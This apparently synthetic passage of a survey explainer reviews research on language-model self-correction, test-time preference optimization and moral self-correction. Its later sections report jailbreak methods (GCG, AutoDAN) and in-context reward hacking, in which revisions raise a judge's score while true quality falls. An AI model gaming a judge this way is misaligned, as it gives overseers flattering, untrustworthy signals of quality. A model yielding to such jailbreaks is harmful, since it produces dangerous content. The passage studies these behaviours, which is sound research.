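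An instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some, so Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wording. Accuracy still dropped, but sometimes by very little. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA. Each drop amounts to one question out of 200. The experiments give strong evidence that unaided revision did not help these models, but how much it hurt depended heavily on the model and the prompt.

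They also re-examined one of Self-Refine's larger gains, on a task that requires writing text with 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt for the first draft did not clearly tell the model to use all of them, while the feedback step checked for missing ones. In their replication, Self-Refine raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1% using seven model calls. Adding an instruction to include all the concepts gave 81.8% in one call, and applying Self-Refine to that draft lowered coverage to 75.1%.

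### What has to hold for self-correction to work

Kamoi and colleagues argued in their 2024 survey that researchers had used the term "self-correction" for studies of three different questions. The first is whether a model can improve its best possible first answer using only its own abilities. The second is whether it can do so with outside information, and the third is whether the result is better than what other methods produce. To answer either of the first two, a study must let the model use everything in its first answer that the revision step uses, if it was available by then. A system that consults a search engine only when revising doesn't meet this requirement, because it could have searched before answering. A system that runs its own code does, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program.

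By these standards, they found no major study that showed a model reliably correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. They located the bottleneck in the feedback: models could usually revise well when the comments were reliable, but could not reliably produce such comments about their own work. Self-correction worked under any of these conditions:

- Checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If someone asks for politicians born in New York, a model can check each name on its list as a separate, simpler question.
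- A reliable outside source supplies the feedback, such as a program that runs the code.
- Developers have trained the model to criticise and revise, which in most of the studies surveyed took large training sets, many with over 100,000 examples.

The first condition has since had a fairly direct test. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer once and then revise without any outside help. Their clearest case is SAT, a type of logic puzzle that lists conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A is true or B is false", and asks for values that satisfy all of them. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution takes one pass down the list. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert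 knowledge. Each cell shows the percentage of all questions that revision fixed, then the percentage it broke:

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 12.7 / 4.1 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
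| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

On SAT, revision fixed many answers and broke almost none. Mistral Large went from 35% to 65%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. This is good evidence that models can correct themselves when they can check their work. But SAT is also where they least need to check it themselves, since a few lines of ordinary code can check a solution without error.

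The changes in the HLE column look more like new guesses than corrections. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% of the questions right at first and 13.5% after revising, but only 2.5% were right both times. A model that recognised its mistakes would have kept more of its correct answers. The gains on SAT don't have this problem, because Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all its correct solutions.

Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate about 23 kinds of BBEH task for how easily a solver could check an answer. Tasks with higher ratings showed larger gains (a rank correlation of 0.65). Revision mostly gave small improvements on word games, with one exception. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue that should point a teammate to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

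Self-correction can make a model's answers worse even when they are easy to check. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and anyone can verify a solution in seconds. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) applied one round of Self-Refine to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and its accuracy on this game fell from 85% to 52%. Revision corrected wrong answers on 5% of the puzzles but replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 38%. Across five kinds of reasoning task, the same step lowered R1's mean score from 69% to 61% and OpenAI o3-mini's from 73% to 70%.

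They had more success when they dropped the critique. In their method, the model reads the task and its first answer, writes out the variables, rules and type of problem, and then solves it again from that description. R1's mean rose to 72% and GPT-4o's from 34% to 51%. A fair test by Kamoi and colleagues' standard would have the model write that description before its first attempt. Until someone runs that comparison, it remains possible that the gain comes mostly from better instructions for solving the problem rather than from correction.

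### Revision against a vote that costs the same

Any of the gains reported by Stav and colleagues might simply come from calling a model two or three times instead of once. Mirzaei tested this possibility in July 2026 with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Under each procedure, the models answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, without access to the correct answers.

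For every question, Mirzaei also sampled 16 independent solutions, then repeatedly drew smaller groups from them to estimate a majority vote's accuracy and token use at each group size. Mirzaei compared each procedure with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens. The table gives the difference in percentage points, and negative figures mean that the vote did better. Mirzaei ran only four of the seven procedures on the 7B model, so there are 36 comparisons. An asterisk marks a difference that stayed significant after a correction for testing several procedures in the same setting.

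| Procedure | 1.5B GSM8K | 1.5B MATH | 3B GSM8K | 3B MATH | 7B GSM8K | 7B MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reasoned answer | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan first, then solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Multi-agent debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
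| Reflexion, forced to retry | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best-of-8, model picks | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

No procedure was reliably better than the vote in any of the 36 tests, and in ten tests the procedure was reliably worse. All ten are in the bottom three rows, where the model inspects its own work and all 18 figures are negative. Under a stricter correction for all 36 tests, only the two largest deficits remain significant.

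The other 26 results do not show that the methods are equal to voting, because with 150 questions the experiment could typically detect gaps of about five or six points and could have missed a smaller benefit.

The 7B results on MATH-500 are also less certain than the table suggests. Mirzaei cut off every response at 1,024 tokens and counted unfinished answers as wrong. This hurts a procedure that returns a single answer more than a vote, which needs only some of its samples to finish. On the 109 questions where every procedure produced a readable answer, best-of-8 scored 2.7 points above the vote, a significant lead, instead of 2.4 points below it. Self-Refine's deficit shrank to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. Those questions are probably easier than the rest, so neither set of results is clearly more reliable.

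Reflexion's positive scores on the smallest model are misleading because that model never retried. It gave one ordinary answer each time, using very little compute, and the "vote" it was compared with was little more than a single sample. The 3B model retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions. Mirzaei's forced version, which always runs three rounds of reflection, did worse than the vote in all six settings.

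Best-of-8 allows the cleanest test, because the model has to choose among eight solutions that a program can also count. The solutions are identical in both cases, and only the way of choosing differs:

| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Vote | Questions where they disagreed | Model right when exactly one was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 30 | 12.5% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 55 | 9.5% |
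| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 17 | 21.4% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 48 | 3.6% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 8 | 20.0% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 24 | 33.3% |

The vote was significantly better for the 1.5B and 3B models. At 7B the gap was one or two points, too small to distinguish from zero. On MATH-500, though, the gap first grew from 11 points at 1.5B to 17 at 3B. The smallest model did poorly partly because it was biased toward the first solution on the list, which it picked about three-quarters of the time.

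The last two columns suggest why the gap closed. The 7B model agreed with the majority far more often, but when it overruled the majority, it was still usually wrong. Mirzaei concludes that the larger model had mostly come to agree with the vote, not to judge better than it. Judging would beat the vote only if the last column rose above 50%. At 7B, those percentages come from only five and six questions, so they are weak evidence of a trend. Training may matter more than size. Mirzaei cites another experiment in which a model trained to verify solutions beat majority voting at around 7B.

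These results apply to mathematics. Voting doesn't work on essays, so self-criticism faces weaker competition there.

### Feedback from outside the model

The case for external feedback is much stronger. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that models improve their answers when a suitable tool or source checks them. Tests do this for code, search engines for factual claims and calculators for arithmetic. In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant checks every step of a formally written proof. Baldur, a 2023 system, uses a model trained to repair failed proofs with feedback from a proof assistant.

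A tool that runs tests mainly helps a model notice its mistakes. Incorrect code can still pass the tests, as happened when Reflexion relied on tests the model had written itself. Proof assistants don't have this weakness, though someone must still check that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, measured how much depends on being told what to fix. They collected 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, and gave each a checklist of about ten items. An answer passed only if another model, GPT-4.1, found that it met every item. The 34 models under test could revise their answers four times. In one condition they got no feedback, and in another they learned which items they had failed. Two models also did the task with the full checklist in view from the first revision on, but without being told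 which items they had failed:

| Model | First answer | Revised, no feedback | Revised, full checklist | Revised, failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | – | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | – | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | – | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

Without feedback, no model gained more than 2.6 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often make a correction but struggle to identify what needs correcting. When given feedback on only half the checklist, the models handled those items well but made little progress on the others. After its first answer, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shrank by about 70%, and it mostly reaffirmed its earlier work.

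The large gains may also reflect information in the checklists. The researchers wrote most of them from reference answers, so an item can reveal what a good answer contains as well as what a draft lacks. Telling a student that an essay should have discussed a particular legal doctrine, for example, gives away part of the answer. The model wrote its first draft without the checklist, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of finding a fault from the effect of knowing the grading criteria.

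Feedback that withholds the answer is harder to use. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer, and the full solution when available, and had it explain each mistake to the model being tested. They masked the final answer in the explanations and allowed up to ten attempts. Better feedback clearly helped. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with these explanations, 26.7 points more than when told only that its answer was wrong.

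Yet every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. Most progress came in the first two to four rounds. On AIME, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short of that accuracy. Jiang and colleagues examined the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning still got wrong, and concluded that it had missed most of them because it failed to use clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after learning that those options were wrong.

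So repair can be a bottleneck too. The results probably differ from those in *RefineBench* because the feedback leaves the model a different kind of work. Adding a missing point to an essay is easier than redoing a derivation after being told what the error is but not the correct result.

### Current frontier models

The experiments above do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 correct themselves. Mirzaei's largest model had 7 billion parameters, and a much larger model may judge its own solutions better than a vote does. The evidence on stronger models is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained slightly from unaided revision in Stav and colleagues' tests, and GPT-5 gained less than two points on *RefineBench*. Neither experiment included a vote using the same amount of compute. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong reasoning model may already correct itself while working out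 its first answer, which would leave fewer errors for a separate revision step to fix.

A model's stated confidence may not help much in deciding when to revise an answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short handwritten answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and reported 67% confidence on average, while Grok 4.5 was right 35% of the time and reported 73%. Five of the six models were no more accurate when they were more confident. The study used only three texts, chosen because the teenager's was the most formal, so it is weak evidence about confidence in general. Still, a loop that revised only low-confidence answers would have left many of the wrong answers in this study unchanged.

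## Can verbal feedback match preference training on helpfulness and safety?

No compiler or answer key can provide outside feedback on advice, explanations or essays. The nearest substitute is a reward model. In January 2025, Li and colleagues used one in a method called test-time preference optimization (TPO). They claimed that two rounds of written critique could make a model with no preference training outperform models that had it.

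### How TPO works

The robotics question discussed earlier was an example of TPO. The full procedure for a request $x$ is:

1. The language model $\mathcal{M}$ samples $N$ answers. A reward model scores each one, and the program stores answers and scores in a cache.
2. The program takes the highest-scoring answer in the cache, $v$, and the lowest-scoring one, $\hat{v}$.
3. A prompt $P_{\text{loss}}$ shows the model both answers and asks why one is better. The reply is a critique, $\ell$.
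4. A second prompt, $P_{\text{grad}}$, has the model turn the critique into instructions for improvement, $g$.
5. A third prompt, $P_{\text{update}}$, contains those instructions. The model samples $N$ new answers from it, and the reward model scores them. They join the cache, and the program returns to step 2.
6. After $D$ rounds, the program returns the highest-scoring answer in the cache.

In symbols, one round is

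$$\ell = \mathcal{M}\big(P_{\text{loss}}(x, v, \hat{v})\big), \qquad g = \mathcal{M}\big(P_{\text{grad}}(\ell)\big), \qquad v_{\text{new}}^{(j)} \sim \mathcal{M}\big(P_{\text{update}}(g)\big), \quad j = 1, \dots, N$$

The usual setting is $N = 5$ and $D = 2$, which takes 19 model calls to produce 15 answers, two critiques and two sets of instructions.

Contrasting a good answer with a bad one accounts for part of TPO's improvement. Li and colleagues also tested a version that revised the best answer without showing the model a worse one. From the second round on, TPO raised the reward score more than this version did. On models that already had preference training, revising without the contrast added little.

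### Why a "textual gradient" is only an analogy

TPO takes two of its three prompts from *TextGrad* (2024), a software framework that imitates how neural networks learn. In ordinary training, a loss function measures the model's error as a number. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through each step of the calculation.

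TextGrad applies the same pattern to text. It treats prompts, intermediate outputs and answers as variables in a graph, with arrows showing which produced which. It starts from an evaluation of the final output and works backwards, asking a language model to comment on each variable given how the system used it and the comments already collected. *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) defines a textual gradient as a criticism of a variable in natural language. TPO is a very small case, since its only variable is the answer.

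| | Gradient descent | TPO |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights $\theta$ | The answer $v$ |
| Loss | A number | A written comparison of two answers |
| Gradient | A rate of change for every weight | Written instructions |
| Update | $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$ | Sample new answers with the instructions in the prompt |

The analogy leaves out the property that makes gradients useful. For a smooth loss and a small step size $\alpha$,

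$$\mathcal{L}(\theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \alpha \,\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L} \rVert^2$$

so a small enough step reduces the loss unless the gradient is zero. Text has no counterpart to a small step. A critique can be wrong, and a model can follow a correct one badly. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, ran experiments on related methods that improve prompts. They found that the methods often helped, but that the gradient analogy did not accurately explain how they behaved.

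TPO never removes answers from its cache, so the best score in the cache can't fall. In this respect, TPO resembles best-of-$N$ with a critique that guides each new batch. The guarantee applies only to the reward model's score.

### The comparison on Llama 3.1 70B

Li and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that had learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They compared it with two models that also had preference training: one they made from the SFT model with DPO, and Meta's Instruct release.

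AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a language model judge prefers an answer to one from a fixed reference model. AlpacaEval's length-controlled score corrects for judges' tendency to favour long answers. XSTest checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. All figures are percentages:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | XSTest | MATH-500 |
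|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| DPO | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 89.8 | 63.4 |
| Instruct | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 88.7 | 66.4 |
| SFT + TPO, two rounds | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| SFT + TPO, two rounds, other reward model | 33.2 | 39.5 | 70.5 | 89.8 | 70.0 |
| SFT + TPO, five rounds of 20 answers | 37.8 | 55.7 | 77.5 | 89.6 | 71.8 |
| Instruct + TPO, two rounds | 39.1 | 48.5 | 69.5 | 89.6 | 71.6 |

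Two rounds of TPO raised the SFT model's Arena-Hard score from 44.1 to about 70, well above both preference-trained models. The SFT model with TPO also clearly led in mathematics. On XSTest, all the models in the table scored within less than three points of each other.

TPO does less well on AlpacaEval, where two rounds put the SFT model about level with DPO and behind Instruct once scores are corrected for length. The raw score is 11 points below the corrected one for the SFT model, 7.5 points above it after two rounds of TPO, and 18 points above it after five large rounds, so the answers were almost certainly getting longer. That would fit the robotics example, where the critique praised the best answer for being comprehensive. The Arena-Hard figures aren't corrected for length, so some of the 26-point gain may also come from longer answers.

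TPO did beat simple selection. On a random sample of prompts, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the best of 30 independent samples 65.2% of the time, and to the best of 60 samples 57.5% of the time. TPO sampled only 15 answers, so its lead doesn't come from having more candidates. This is better evidence for verbal feedback than most of the results on mathematics, where critique usually did worse than voting. The important difference is probably the reward model, which gives the critic information the writer lacks.

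### What the comparison leaves out

Before TPO began, the model had already learned from many example answers how to act as an assistant, and it scored 44.1 on Arena-Hard. The experiment therefore tests whether critique can replace the last stage of training, but not whether it can replace the earlier stages.

TPO also depends on preference data, since someone must collect comparisons and train the reward model before the first query. But TPO doesn't use the reward model to change the language model.

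The headline result compares 15 answers and two critiques with a single answer from each trained model. The last row of the table is a fairer comparison because Instruct gets the same two rounds. The two models then score about the same on Arena-Hard, at 69.7 and 69.5, but Instruct still leads by six points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. So preference training still helped on AlpacaEval, and critique raised the trained model's score further.

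Li and colleagues also report results on two benchmarks that have no official scoring method: HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and BeaverTails, which covers safety. They scored both with the reward model that guided TPO. On HH-RLHF, TPO raised the SFT model's score from −4.1 to −0.6, close to Instruct's −0.5 and above DPO's −2.8. On BeaverTails, the SFT model with TPO reached −4.8, against −6.4 for Instruct and −6.7 for DPO. But TPO should score well on these tests because it selects its answers using the same reward model. The DPO model was trained with that reward model but could not use it to check its answers at test time.

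One result partly answers this objection. When TPO used a different reward model, the original reward model gave its HH-RLHF answers a score of 0.1, higher than when TPO optimised for the original directly. So the gain does not come only from the biases of one reward model. Both reward models could still overrate the same features, such as length.

Finally, the method needs a capable model. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average reward of new answers on HH-RLHF fell with each round. Because of the cache, the final answer would still have scored at least as well as the best first draft, but TPO was then effectively best-of-5 sampling with more computation. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to weak instruction following and suggest that training small models for the critique steps might help.

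### Later tests and successors

Outside tests have given TPO mixed marks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, compared it with training on the same 8B model. Their own method, TMPC, splits answers into pieces such as sentences, keeps the highest-scoring pieces, and has the model write the next full answer around them. One task was translating Chinese fiction a passage at a time. The scores come from an automatic translation metric, and higher is better:

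| Method | Into English | Into Russian | Into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| SFT on preferred translations | 93.5 | 89.1 | 93.5 |
| DPO | 90.2 | 82.2 | 93.5 |
| Best-of-60 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| TPO | 88.8 | 92.6 | 87.7 |
| TMPC | 94.6 | 91.5 | 91.7 |

TPO beat DPO by ten points in Russian but lost to it in the other two languages. In German, TPO did slightly worse than the baseline. So an 8B model can benefit from TPO on some tasks, but not reliably. Ordinary imitation of good translations beat TPO in two of the three languages and clearly beat DPO in two.

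On the MBPP programming problems, TPO reached 48% after four rounds and TMPC reached 61%. The loop's reward was the share of tests passed, and the same tests determined the final score, so only a programmer who already has a full set of tests could expect similar gains.

*Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reran TPO on 70B models compressed to save memory. On Arena-Hard 2, a newer version of the benchmark, the SFT model scored 5.5 alone and 6.0 with TPO, behind DPO at 6.3 and Instruct at 6.8. On AlpacaEval 2, as in 2025, five rounds of TPO beat Instruct on the raw score, 22.2 to 18.2, but lost on the length-controlled one, 18.3 to 21.7. The set-up seems to have weakened every model. Instruct, for example, solved only 24% of MATH-500, against 66.4% in the original study. The Arena-Hard 2 differences are also very small. Still, TPO did not repeat its original lead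 of more than ten points over both trained models.

Mo and colleagues' own method, TSAN, has the model analyse several good answers and merge their strengths before the usual critique. Applied to gpt-oss 20B, an open reasoning model, TSAN raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 61.6 to 67.9, while TPO raised it to 63.9. TPO lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 96% to 95%, though the model had little room to improve on that benchmark.

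With Qwen-3-Plus, TSAN raised the raw AlpacaEval score from 68.4 to 71.7 and the Arena-Hard 2 score from 47.3 to 72.1, but the length-controlled score fell from 65.1 to 57.6. That drop is a warning sign, and it does not show up in the other two scores.

Other successors rely less on critique. *MEMETRON* (Nguyen and Tulabandhula, 2025) keeps a population of answers, picks high-scoring pairs, and has the model fuse each pair into several candidates. The fusion prompt includes some written analysis, but the program retains whichever answers the reward model scores highest.

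Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, drop both the critique and the separate reward model. They score an answer by how much more likely it becomes when the user's stated preference is in the prompt. Leaving out a discount factor, the score is

$$S(y) = (1-\lambda)\,\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \lambda\, \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x, p)$$

where $p$ is the preference and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At $\lambda = 1$ the score is the model's ordinary log-probability with the preference in view, and larger values favour answers that suit the preference especially well. Suppose a student wants enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes games. A list of puzzle apps fits the question, and its probability should drop once the model reads the second half of the request. REAR would then rank a study group above the apps. This suits personal preferences, which a developer can't train into one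 set of weights for everyone. It can't supply a standard that the model has never learned.

### Correcting biased and harmful answers

Safety looks like a promising use for self-correction, because recognising a harmful answer is often easier than spotting a faulty step in a proof. The first large experiments supported this. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained with some RLHF.

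One test used BBQ, a set of questions designed to expose stereotypes. In a typical item, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "can't tell." Ganguli and colleagues asked each question three ways: plainly, with an added request to avoid bias and stereotypes, and with that request plus a prompt to reason about how to avoid them. In a model with 175 billion parameters, the third version cut the bias score by 84% relative to the plain question. The effect appeared at about 22 billion parameters and grew with model size.

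The request came before the model's first answer, so the model was not revising anything, despite the name "moral self-correction". The result shows that a large model can apply a standard when reminded of it. This is consistent with Constitutional AI's finding that large models removed harm about as well without a written critique.

The experiments also showed that such a reminder can easily overshoot. In a test on law school course admissions, the largest model was 3% less likely to favour admission when a student was Black rather than white. With the request and the reasoning step, it became 7% more likely. With the request alone, the model was equally likely to favour admission for both groups after about 600 steps of RLHF. With the reasoning step added, this took about 200 steps. With more training, the model favoured Black students. The prompt's effect depended on preference training,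 so the experiment can't show that prompting replaces it.

Later work lowered the size threshold for self-correction. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues this, and *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found gains in models with 7 billion parameters. The second paper presents a theorem about when such correction can work and also tests a loop in which the model answers, checks its answer and revises it.

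On BBQ, this loop improved Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat in every category, except that Llama 2 got slightly worse on physical appearance. Vicuna gained most in the categories where the checks were most accurate. Wang and colleagues then controlled the critique directly. Adding errors steadily reduced the benefit, and comments in words helped more than numbers alone. The model improved for up to three rounds with correct critiques, but began to deteriorate after about one round with its own. A 1.8-billion-parameter model could not improve even with correct critiques.

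They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering harmful requests. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The first two columns use GCG, which searches automatically for strings of text that break the model's defences, and AutoDAN writes more natural-looking prompts:

| Model and defence | GCG, tailored to each request | GCG, transferred | AutoDAN |
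|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 95% | 90% | 91% |
| Vicuna, reminder to be responsible | 94% | 59% | 88% |
| Vicuna, safe examples in the prompt | 4% | 17% | 86% |
| Vicuna, self-check | 1% | 0% | 29% |
| Llama 2, none | 38% | 41% | 12% |
| Llama 2, self-check | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models recognised harmful answers with close to 100% accuracy, which explains most of the improvement. A jailbreak that gets a model to write bomb instructions doesn't necessarily stop it from recognising them as bomb instructions. For Llama 2, though, the simple reminder and the safe examples also cut every attack's success rate to 0%, so the check added nothing there. An attacker who knows about the check can also try to fool it, which would be a harder test than these attacks. A model that refuses everything would score 0% too, so a defence like this also needs to be tested on harmless requests.

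The newer evidence on bias is less uniform. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on descriptions of a person that varied by race, age, class, weight and eight other attributes. They measured how pleasant or unpleasant each model's internal representation of "person" was, and how much this varied between descriptions. Telling the models to review the answer for bias cut the variation by an average of 73% to 88%, depending on the model. The measure is a squared distance, so a 73% cut roughly halves the typical spread.

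But in every model, reflection strengthened the bias in some categories, sometimes beyond its original level. A developer who checked only the average would not know which groups the loop had made worse off. Small changes in wording also changed the responses. Llama 3.1 refused questions about intelligence under one instruction and answered them under another with the same meaning.

Researchers also disagree about what a moral instruction changes inside a model. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave a 7B model the same instruction round after round. Multiple-choice answers usually settled after one round, and toxic text took about six. They conclude that the instruction activates moral concepts in the model's internal states and makes it more certain of its output. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024)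 interprets the effect as superficial because the instruction supplies a context in which moral text is likely, without making the internal states more moral. Its evidence includes toxic phrases that went undetected and revisions that appended text. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) finds that models neither distinguish moral from immoral text well nor use outside feedback effectively.

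That last finding is hard to reconcile with the jailbreak results, but the difference between the tasks may explain it. Instructions for a crime are easier to recognise than a stereotype, which can appear in an ordinary sentence about a surgeon and a nurse.

### When revision improves only the score

Repeatedly revising an output to win a judge's approval can exploit the judge's mistakes. In-context reward hacking occurs when these revisions raise the judge's score while true quality stalls or falls. It can happen within a single conversation because it doesn't require any change to the model's weights.

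Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, demonstrated reward hacking with 23 personal essays from students' college applications. One copy of a model judged each essay, writing comments and giving a score out of 10, and another copy rewrote the essay five times. Both used the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Pan and colleagues then paid 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays by that rubric. Three people scored each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.

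When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, the judge and the human raters gave the originals about the same scores. With rewriting, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores had fallen by the last rewrite. Both kept rising only for grammar. Human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one rewrite or got worse.

The inflation came from the history that judge and author shared, not simply from GPT-3.5 being a poor judge of essays. When Pan and colleagues had the same model score each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. When judge and author saw the same number of past rounds, the judge's scores drifted away from the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers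 of rounds.

Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model with the same context misread the rubric in the same ways, so the judge mistakes the author's errors for improvements. Scoring each draft in a fresh context, without its history, is a practical precaution, but it may not be enough. The fresh judge in the experiment had no influence on the writing, and a loop that optimised that judge's scores could come to exploit its errors too.

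GPT-4 showed the problem less. The scores it gave were still too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. This is encouraging for stronger models, though two models and 23 essays are weak evidence for a trend. The later tests of TPO, TMPC and TSAN on open-ended answers used automatic judges, so they don't show whether people would agree with the gains. In the Qwen-3-Plus result, raw win rates rose while length-controlled ones fell, and that kind of divergence would justify asking people.

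*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the problem in simpler methods. It shows that under best-of-$N$, true quality typically rises and then falls as $N$ grows, and proves that this pattern is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that select by an imperfect score. It proposes a procedure, HedgeTune, for choosing how hard to optimise. The reward model's score does not reveal the turning point, so finding it requires an independent measure of quality.

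Preference training has the same weakness, and neither approach is always safer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares hacking through weights, selection and prompts. How much a method changes the model's behaviour limits the damage a flawed score can do, but which method is most vulnerable also depends on where the flaw lies.

Suppose a reward model scores one absurd answer 10 points too high, all other answers score the same, and the language model produces the absurd one once in 10,000 tries. By the formulas given earlier, best-of-16 would return it about 0.16% of the time, because it can only choose among the answers sampled. Preference training with $\beta = 1$, run to its exact solution, would multiply the odds of that answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it would appear about 69% of the time. Now suppose the flaw is extra credit for length. Long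 answers are common, so best-of-$N$ will select them even when $N$ is small, and a critique requesting more detail directly prompts the model to write them.

### What a loop leaves unchanged

Preference training changes what a model does by default. A loop changes only the answers that pass through it. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share $h$ of requests, a loop covers a share $c$ of them, and it catches and repairs a share $r$ of the harmful answers it covers. The share of harmful answers that remains is

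$$h\,(1 - c\,r)$$

If 2% of answers are harmful at first ($h$), the loop covers 90% of those ($c$), and it fixes 95% of the ones it covers ($r$), then 0.29% of answers are still harmful. More than two-thirds of these never went through the loop. A perfect critic would lower the figure only to 0.20%, so at these rates widening coverage can reduce harmful answers more than improving the critic can.

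Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the feedback loop, and a developer may skip the loop to give faster replies. Preference training changes the weights themselves, so its effects remain wherever the model is run, although further training can undo them. Agents raise a different problem because they act before they report. Checking an agent's final message can't undo an email it has already sent, so the loop has to inspect each action before the agent takes it.

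Inside the loop, the improvement lasts only while the context supports it. Liu and colleagues interrupted a series of moral instructions with an immoral one in rounds 2, 5 and 8. Each time, the model's internal representation immediately became much more toxic, however many moral instructions had come before.

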